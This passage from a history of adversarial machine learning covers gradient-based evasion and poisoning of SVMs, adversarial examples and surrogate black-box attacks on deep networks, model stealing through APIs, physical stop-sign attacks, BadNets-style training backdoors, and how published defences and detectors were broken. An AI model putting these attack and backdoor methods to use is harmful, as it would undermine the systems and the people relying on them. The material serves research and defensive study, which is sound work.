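−2γ Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

Each step against this gradient moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. Support vectors far from the input have almost no influence, so the best change depends on where the input is, and the attacker recalculates it after every step.

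The search can still get stuck, or end up among inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional mimicry term, so that the attacker minimises

g(x) − λ · (estimated density of legitimate examples around x)

A larger λ pulls the input more strongly towards known legitimate examples. It also makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need to make more changes to the input.

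An attacker who doesn't know the weights or the training data can collect similar examples, submit them to the target, train a surrogate on the target's outputs, and run the search on the surrogate. Šrndić and Laskov had already pointed out that an attacker could train a surrogate, and the new paper measured how well it worked.

### Results on digits and PDF files

The first test used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 until the model classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the model reliably misclassified the image, but the image only weakly resembled a 7. With the term, it looked like a mixture of the two digits. They called this a toy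 example and used it mainly because readers can see what the attack does.

The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half for training and half for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless files.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM. In most cases the attack kept adding the same keyword, /Linearized. The RBF model took more additions to evade, but it also missed more malicious files as the number of additions grew, and with some settings the mimicry term made evasion much more likely. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes these results as the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable to evasion, contrary to an earlier report.

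The new tests used different features and far fewer files, so they do not show that the gradient attack would have worked on Šrndić and Laskov's own detector. But Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, reported that another technique, reverse mimicry, could easily defeat detectors based on PDF structure. It starts with a harmless file and hides malicious content inside it. Šrndić and Laskov had tested only attacks that start with a malicious file.

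Biggio and colleagues also attacked small neural networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. At first these seemed much more robust than the SVMs. The reason lies in the formula for the gradient. If δₖ is the output of hidden unit k, wₖ the weight from that unit to the output, and vₖᵢ the weight from feature i to the unit, then

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σ wₖδₖ(1 − δₖ)vₖᵢ

The network's output g, which lies between 0 and 1, is close to 1 when the network is almost certain that a file is malicious. The factor g(1 − g) is then close to zero. At g = 0.999, it is about 0.001. A step changes the score so little that the search stops almost immediately. The mimicry term gave the search a direction to follow, and the attack evaded the networks much more often. Without that second test, Biggio and colleagues might have wrongly concluded that the networks were robust, much as Šrndić and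 Laskov had done with the RBF model.

Keeping the target secret from attackers did very little to protect it. An attacker who trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, succeeded almost as often as one with full knowledge of the target. Surrogates trained on the files' true labels worked about as well as those trained on the target's labels, so the attacker hardly needed the target's output. Both results depend on the attacker collecting files from the same source as the designer.

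Biggio and colleagues suggested defending models by adding attack files to the training data or by designing the models to accept only inputs close to known legitimate ones. They thought either defence would probably cause more false alarms.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

An attacker can also use gradients to poison a model, but the calculation is harder because changing the training data changes the model itself. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to do this for SVMs. The attacker adds one training example x_c, with a label fixed in advance, and wants the trained model to do as badly as possible on m separate validation examples:

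maximise over x_c: Σ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, m

where f is the score function of the SVM trained on the original data plus x_c. This is a two-level optimisation problem. At the inner level, the designer trains the model to minimise loss on the training data. At the outer level, the attacker moves x_c to maximise the loss of whatever model that training produces.

Retraining the SVM for every possible x_c to find the most harmful one is infeasible, because a digit image has 784 pixels and they can be combined in far too many ways. Biggio and colleagues instead relied on the fact that the trained SVM changes smoothly when x_c moves slightly, as long as the move does not change which examples are support vectors or which of them lie on the wrong side of the margin. The attacker can then use a formula to calculate how the model would respond to the move, and use the result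 to calculate the gradient of the validation loss.

The attacker copies a real example, gives it the wrong label, and then moves it in small steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, the attacker updates the SVM and recalculates the gradient. The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while the roles of the training examples stay the same.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on three pairs of MNIST digits, using a linear SVM and 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label alone did considerably less damage. The attack gradually straightened a 7 labelled as a 1 until it looked more like a 1.

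The small training set partly explains why one image did so much harm. The simulated attacker also knew the training data and could choose the label, which Biggio and colleagues identify as an important practical limitation. In a spam filter, for example, users often decide the labels. The calculation is harder for deep networks because their training problem, unlike an SVM's, is not convex. Four years later, Papernot and Goodfellow (2016) still described finding effective poisoning points for deep networks as an open problem in *Breaking things is easy*.

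### Why nobody had attacked deep networks

*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits these two papers with the first gradient-based poisoning and evasion attacks. The poisoning method is specific to SVMs, but the evasion method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including deep networks.

The timing explains part of the delay. A deep network won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, in autumn 2012, a few weeks after the Dagstuhl workshop. The first well-known attack on deep networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, appeared at the end of 2013, and Goodfellow has an email from 2012 that mentions the work. The neglect therefore lasted little more than a year after deep networks had beaten other methods at recognising objects. It is harder to explain why neither security researchers nor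 deep learning researchers had looked earlier.

Security researchers mostly studied the models used in security systems, which were simpler than deep networks. Huang and colleagues name Bayesian learners and SVMs as typical examples. *A fast and precise malicious PDF filter*, a 2012 conference paper, compares several kinds of model and selects a linear one. Simple models also had a practical advantage because, as Šrndić and Laskov note, security administrators like detectors whose decisions can be justified. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) observe that papers before Szegedy and colleagues generally attacked systems with a security function, such as spam or virus detection, while later papers examine the security of machine learning in any application.

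This is good evidence about security researchers, who started from systems that already had attackers, but much weaker evidence about the people who built deep networks and could have tested them at any time.

A second possible explanation is that security and deep learning researchers met at different venues, but a lack of interest is more likely than a lack of contact. The poisoning paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and the 2007 workshop at NIPS led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. Deep learning researchers published at the same conferences and could easily have come across the work on attacks. The Dagstuhl organisers evidently thought the security and machine learning communities needed bringing together, and both Serban and colleagues and Biggio and Roli complain that later papers on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research.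 But those papers were written after 2013, so their missing citations are only indirect evidence about the years before.

Papernot and Goodfellow offer a third explanation in the first post on their blog, cleverhans. They write that until a few years earlier, machine learning did so badly on tasks such as recognising objects that a failure was "the rule, rather than the exception". Goodfellow repeated the argument in 2018, adding that most researchers therefore found adversarial examples uninteresting. He also said that models began to reach human-level results on several benchmarks around 2013.

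The dates fit this explanation well, and so does the earlier history, because spam filters and malware detectors were already accurate enough for a successful attack to be interesting. But the explanation is a recollection by two researchers who helped to start the later work, and neither gives evidence of what others thought at the time. It also fails for handwritten digits, which neural networks had been reading with error rates of about 1% since the 1990s. Banks used such networks to read cheques, and fraudsters would have had an obvious motive to cause mistakes, so a lack of attackers does not explain the neglect here either.

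## Adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013 to 2017

The best-known attack on deep networks came out of research into what they learn. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) began with the units in a network's upper layers. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most strongly. If those images were all digits with a round lower stroke, the unit seemed to detect round lower strokes. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units gave groups of images as meaningful as those from single units.

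They then examined how a network's answer changes when the image changes slightly. They were looking for the smallest change that would turn one class into another, and expected it to visibly alter the object or its background, according to Biggio and Roli. Instead, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

For an image x and a wrong class l of their choice, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that solves

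minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here f gives the network's answer, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large deep network, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network moves towards answering l. They used L-BFGS, a standard search method that follows the gradient, and tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong answer. The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published a few months earlier also searches over inputs, but it fixes the budget and makes the model as wrong as possible.

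"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported a search for small changes to images that would make a network misclassify them. The search succeeded on every image tried. The networks tested included small ones trained on MNIST digits, one with about a billion weights trained on images from YouTube, and AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. For 64 images given to AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 grey levels. AlexNet classified every altered image shown in the paper as an ostrich.

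Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits barely readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

More surprisingly, the altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained three small networks. They altered images to fool the first network, then tested them on the other two. One of these had a different design, and the other was trained on the second half of the data. The table shows these two networks' error rates on the altered images.

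| Change to the images | Different design, same data | Same design, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the attacked network (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools the first network moves an image barely past that network's boundary between classes, so a second network with a slightly different boundary can still classify the image correctly. Larger changes fooled other networks much more often.

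Szegedy and colleagues did not know why adversarial examples exist. They suggested that such inputs are so rare that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet lie close to almost every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change in its input, and these limits multiply to about 790,000. A small enough limit would guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image, but a large one does not prove that any change actually grows that much.

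### The argument from linearity

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too linear. Many people had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Goodfellow and his colleagues also rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the input space.

Take a linear model with n inputs, and let m be the average size of its weights, ignoring their signs. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε should raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one. The score then rises by

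ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score of a model with 1,000 inputs shifts by 1.0. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Its score shifts by about 150, although no input changes by more than 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1, they typically shift the score by only εm√n, or about 0.4, which would explain why noise does so little harm.

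Spammers who added good words to a message used the same arithmetic, but an image has so many inputs that each change can be too small to see.

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose its parts to behave almost linearly because this makes training easier. Over short distances, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input should therefore tell the attacker much the same as the weights of a linear model. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

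x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the loss for the correct class, and sign replaces each number in its gradient with +1 or −1. If the gradient values for three pixels are 0.2, −0.003 and 1.5, and ε is 0.01, the attacker changes those pixels by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01. The attack needs only one gradient calculation, while the search by Szegedy and colleagues needs many.

For a linear model, the method gives the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. A logistic regression model that had a 1.6% error rate at telling 3s from 7s got 99% wrong at ε = 0.25. A deep network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

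The linear view may also explain transfer. If only the direction of the change matters, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights, a change that fools one model should fool others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving images that fooled a deep network to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a nonlinear RBF model, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not explain all the shared mistakes.

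### Objections to the linear explanation

A later attack showed that the networks bend noticeably even within small budgets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

Here α is the step size, and clip moves any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the repeated steps caused more errors than one large step for every ε below 48, on a scale from 0 to 255. If the network were linear within the budget, both methods would have produced the same image, because the signs of the gradient would never change.

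The formula εmn also leaves out the size of the score before the attack. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of inputs, so with weights of the same size the attacker can shift the score four times as far. But the original score is then a sum over four times as many inputs and may grow just as much. A model with many inputs is therefore not necessarily easy to fool.

Biggio and Roli argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because of the features they learn. The earlier layers turn an image into a set of numbers, which the last layer uses to pick a class. Two almost identical images can produce very different numbers, so on their account, changing only the last layer will not fix the problem.

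The linear argument explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large effect, and it led to a fast attack that works. It is weaker as a complete explanation, and four years later *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) still described the proposed causes as conjectures. A later section covers a more recent account based on "non-robust features".

### Attacks through queries

These attacks all require the network's weights, or a second network trained on similar data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether an attacker could succeed with almost no data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that automatically trained deep networks for customers, and received access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could send it images and see the labels it returned, but did not know its design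 or weights.

The attack builds a surrogate as follows:

1. Collect a few examples. In one version, Papernot and colleagues drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send them to the target and train the surrogate on the labels it returns.
3. For each image, calculate which small pixel changes would most affect the surrogate's score for that label, and make a new image with those changes. This doubles the collection.
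4. Return to step 2 with the larger collection.

The new images lie where the surrogate's output changes fastest, so their labels help locate the target's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues had also tried making new images by adding random noise, but surrogates trained on those images learned nothing useful.

After six rounds, the 100 drawings had grown to 6,400 images. The surrogate trained on them classified only 67% of MNIST test digits correctly. But when Papernot and colleagues used it to alter digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier got 78.72% of them wrong. Starting from 150 real MNIST digits instead of the drawings raised the error rate to 84.24%. When they used the same strategy with logistic regression surrogates, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of altered inputs, respectively.

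These were real services, but Papernot and colleagues had created the target models in their own accounts, and a change of 0.3 per pixel is easy to see. In their test on a local target, success ranged from 43% to 76% and was highest when the surrogate had the same design as the target, although they describe the surrogate's design as having little effect. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the attack to surrogates and targets that are not deep networks, including SVMs and decision trees.

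Some attackers want a copy of the model itself, for example to avoid paying for each query. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted models from Amazon and from BigML, another company that hosted models for customers. Both services returned a confidence score with each answer. For logistic regression, a confidence p gives the attacker the equation

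log( p / (1 − p) ) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

The attacker chose the inputs x, so only the n + 1 weights are unknown, and n + 1 suitable queries are enough to calculate them all. For a two-class model of MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, this means 785 queries. Companies can make extraction harder by returning only the label. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks were still possible, though *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

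### Printed images and road signs

Until 2016, attackers of neural networks fed the altered file directly into the model. In a robot or car, the image comes from a camera, and blur or poor lighting might wipe out small changes to the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They printed normal and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone, and gave the photos to the classifier. The table shows its accuracy at ε = 16, again on a scale from 0 to 255, with 102 random images for each attack.

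| Attack | Photos of unaltered images | Altered images before printing | Photos of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Repeated small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Repeated small steps towards the least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The most effective attack on digital images was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its repeated steps produce more delicate patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. They had not tried to make the changes survive being photographed, so these results are a lower limit on what an attacker could do.

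Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did try. They wanted a stop sign that a network would misread from many distances and angles, so they looked for the change δ that makes

λ‖M·δ‖ + (penalty for colours a printer cannot reproduce) + (average loss over many views of the sign)

as small as possible. The loss is measured against the wrong class they wanted, in this case a 45 mph speed limit. M restricts the change to chosen areas of the sign, and λ sets how much its size matters. The views include real photographs and artificially cropped or brightened ones.

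Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers that looked like graffiti or abstract art, and tested them on a network they had trained to recognise 17 kinds of American road sign with 91% accuracy. With the abstract stickers on a real stop sign, the network classified it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 test positions, 5 to 40 feet away. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The network made the same error in 84.8% of those frames, whereas it had classified the sign correctly in every frame without the stickers.

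This was still some way from an attack on a self-driving car. Eykholt and colleagues knew the network's weights and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With random crops, the network was wrong in 90% of cases but gave the attackers' chosen answer in only 70% on average. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene before it is classified. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argues that the attack did not work on such models. By the end of the year, Eykholt and colleagues reported an improved version that could fool a detector called YOLO.

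*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes physical 3D objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. It also discusses earlier work in which printed eyeglass frames made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer in photos taken from the front.

### Backdoors

Training a large network took weeks on many processors, so people often paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could do. In their threat model, the user chooses the network's design, and the supplier can change anything about the training. The user accepts the trained weights only if the network is accurate enough on a private test set.

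Gu and colleagues added images with a trigger and a wrong label to the training data. The network learned the normal task, but it also learned to give the wrong label to images containing the trigger. Users can't find this backdoor by testing the network on their own images, because those images don't contain the trigger. With a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, the backdoor worked reliably, while accuracy on normal signs fell by less than 1%.

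They then took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained it on clean data to recognise Swedish ones, as a user might do with a downloaded model. The backdoor partly survived the retraining, and accuracy on Swedish signs was 25% lower on average when the trigger was present.

Gu and colleagues note that earlier security research on deep networks had mainly concerned adversarial examples. The closest earlier work they found was a poisoning attack in which the attacker controlled 10% of the training data and made a network misclassify one class 99% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal such an attack. Research on training-time attacks against deep networks was therefore still rare in 2017, nine years after the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

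### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli object to papers that date the field to 2014, and they also say that deep learning researchers rediscovered known results. Their examples include attacks through surrogate models and repeated gradient steps within a limit on how far the input may change. Biggio and colleagues had used both in 2013.

The reference lists support part of this complaint. None of the 13 works that Szegedy and colleagues cited is about attacks on learning systems. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues cited none of the research on spam or malware, and they presented the vulnerability of linear models as overlooked, ten years after Dalvi and colleagues attacked a linear spam filter. But later, Kurakin and colleagues cited both Dalvi's paper and the 2013 gradient attack, and Gu and colleagues began their account of earlier work with spam filters.

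Biggio and Roli also have a personal interest, since much of the neglected work is their own. They acknowledge that the two groups made their discoveries in parallel and started from different questions. Biggio and colleagues studied how to evade detectors that people were already attacking, and their changes to images of digits were visible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could fool the best image networks of the time, including on tasks where nobody had a motive to attack. The earlier research did not predict this result, which understandably attracted more attention than evading a PDF filter.

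The missed connection probably did harm later research. Because Szegedy and colleagues had defined adversarial examples by the smallest change that works, many later researchers treated small changes as part of the definition. Biggio and Roli consider this the main misconception about evasion. The smallest change is useful for measuring how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would change the input as much as the limits allow to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. This also makes the attack more likely to work on other models. They point out that several defences that seemed to work against the smallest changes failed against high-confidence attacks.

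Defensive distillation hid the model's gradient from attackers, who then got past the defence by crafting their attacks on a surrogate model. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered both misleading gradients and effective surrogates in 2013. Designers who knew those results might have tested such a defence more thoroughly before publishing it. Security researchers could also make this kind of mistake, as Šrndić and Laskov had with their PDF detector.

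## Defences for image classifiers and how they were tested, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 there were few defences for deep networks, and most gave only partial protection. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed one that seemed to do much better. Distillation was originally used to train a small network that could run on a phone to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues instead trained a network to imitate another of the same size. They reasoned that attacks depend on steep gradients, so a network whose output barely reacts to small changes in its input should be harder to fool.

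Their method, defensive distillation, uses the softmax, the formula at the end of a classifier that turns the scores z₁, z₂, … for the classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. With two classes, scores of 5 and 3 give 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 50.5% and 49.5% at T = 100. The designer proceeds as follows:

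1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, for example 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network to reproduce these probabilities, at the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

In tests by Papernot and colleagues, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. With the right settings, it shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰.

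### How Carlini and Wagner broke distillation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. They first worked out why earlier attacks had failed. At temperature T = 100, the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The sum of the absolute values of an image's scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

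The scores stay large when the designer sets the temperature back to 1. In the example, 5 and 3 become 500 and 300, and the second class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using the usual 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, and often the gradient too, so the attack has no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues had run into a milder form of this problem in 2013, when their search stalled on neural networks that gave their answers a probability close to 1.

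Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by using the scores directly, without the softmax. To turn image x into an image x′ that the network puts in class t, their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( (highest score of any other class) − z_t, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the score for class t approaches and then exceeds the other scores, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Because f uses a difference between two scores, its gradient is still useful when the scores are in the hundreds. The attacker can also seek a more confident mistake by raising κ, because f then keeps falling until the score for class t leads by κ.

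The attack needed somewhat larger changes on distilled networks. With randomly chosen target classes, the average size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖₂, rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this benefit marginal, although the figure for CIFAR-10 nearly doubled.

Carlini and Wagner tested whether raising the temperature (T) used in defensive distillation made networks more robust. In the original experiments on the defence, the success rate of attacks on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With Carlini and Wagner's new attack, the temperature had no effect on how much the attacker had to change an image, so raising it had only made the older attack fail more often.

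Finally, they got past distillation without using the distilled network's gradient. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on a distilled one. With the confidence parameter κ set to 40, all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough for almost all to transfer, so distillation did make transfer harder, but an attacker could compensate by raising κ.

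### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that defensive distillation can be seen as an example.

Designers can also mask gradients deliberately. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that the defence's own design makes useless. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model set out in each defence's paper.

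One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.68 gives the same row, while raising it past 0.7 turns the next 0 into a 1. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though the number of ones grows as the pixel value rises.

To attack it, Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the staircase were a ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces an adversarial example. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA also works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

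Other defences made random changes to each image or to the network, so the gradient differed each time it was calculated. An attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method researchers had already used to make objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. One defence randomly resized each image and added a border. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack over more random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

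| Defence | Data | Accuracy reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of others | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
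| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and their reported figures held up, apart from small differences between tests. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST that still classified 55% of the attacked digits correctly.

Combining weak defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on several combinations, including a group of detectors meant to recognise adversarial examples. These were not significantly harder to get past than their individual parts.

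### Thirteen defences with better tests

These results changed how researchers tested defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly 100% by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them, including those whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

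| Defence | How it is meant to work | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Each layer passes on only its largest outputs | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks learn to give varied probabilities to the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
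| Mixup inference | The network averages its scores over blends of the image with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | A program deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | A classifier picks a class, and a detector for that class can reject the image | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | The detectors themselves pick the class | 55% | 37% |

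These figures are all for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it was only 0.01. The remaining defences include two detectors of adversarial images, which the new attacks evaded every time, and a defence for speech recognition. The speech defence raised the change an attacker typically needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

Ensemble diversity does not hide the gradient, but its designers had tested it too weakly, stopping several of their attacks after only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Running the attack three times from different random starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, and a few repetitions of it reduced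 accuracy to zero.

The designers reported that their defence, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.5). Changes that large can turn every image the same plain grey, which makes it impossible for any classifier to tell ten classes apart. The 40% therefore showed that the attack was failing, but the designers misread it. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a calculation in the defence's implementation that should have made no difference but made the gradients numerically unstable.

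The flaw in asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to spot, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive. In its second version, one detector per class gives the image a score, and the highest score decides the class. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising all the scores together, which leaves the answer unchanged. The better attack raises one wrong class's score relative to the rest, repeats this for every other wrong class, and keeps the best result. This lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

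The detectors had a different weakness. One, from the paper *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. Standard attacks produce images that the network is either barely or extremely confident about, and both kinds react to noise differently from normal images. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of a normal image from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of these images, although *The Odds are Odd* had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

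These samples of published defences were not random. Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not mean that every defence of the period was useless, and some of the thirteen still had some effect. But there is strong evidence that published accuracy figures were unreliable, and twelve of the thirteen research teams confirmed that the new results were correct. The thirteen papers also show that researchers were working on defences. They proposed many, and a later section discusses why so many weak ones were published.

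All of these attackers had full knowledge of the model. A broken defence might still help against someone who can only send queries, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this possibility for nine defences. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, but they think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker query the network and know its design and training method.

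### Adversarial training

Adversarial training survived these tests better than any other defence without a guarantee. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed it in 2014, using images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

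Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss on image x with correct label y, and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimum is the designer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low despite those changes. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack limited to those changes could succeed.

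Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated small steps, like the attack Kurakin and colleagues had used, but starts from a random point within the budget. Suppose ε is 8 and each step is 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the random start leaves a pixel at its original value of 100. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps and stays there because it has hit the limit of the budget.

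For each batch of training images, the computer runs this attack against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, it runs the attack against the adjusted network.

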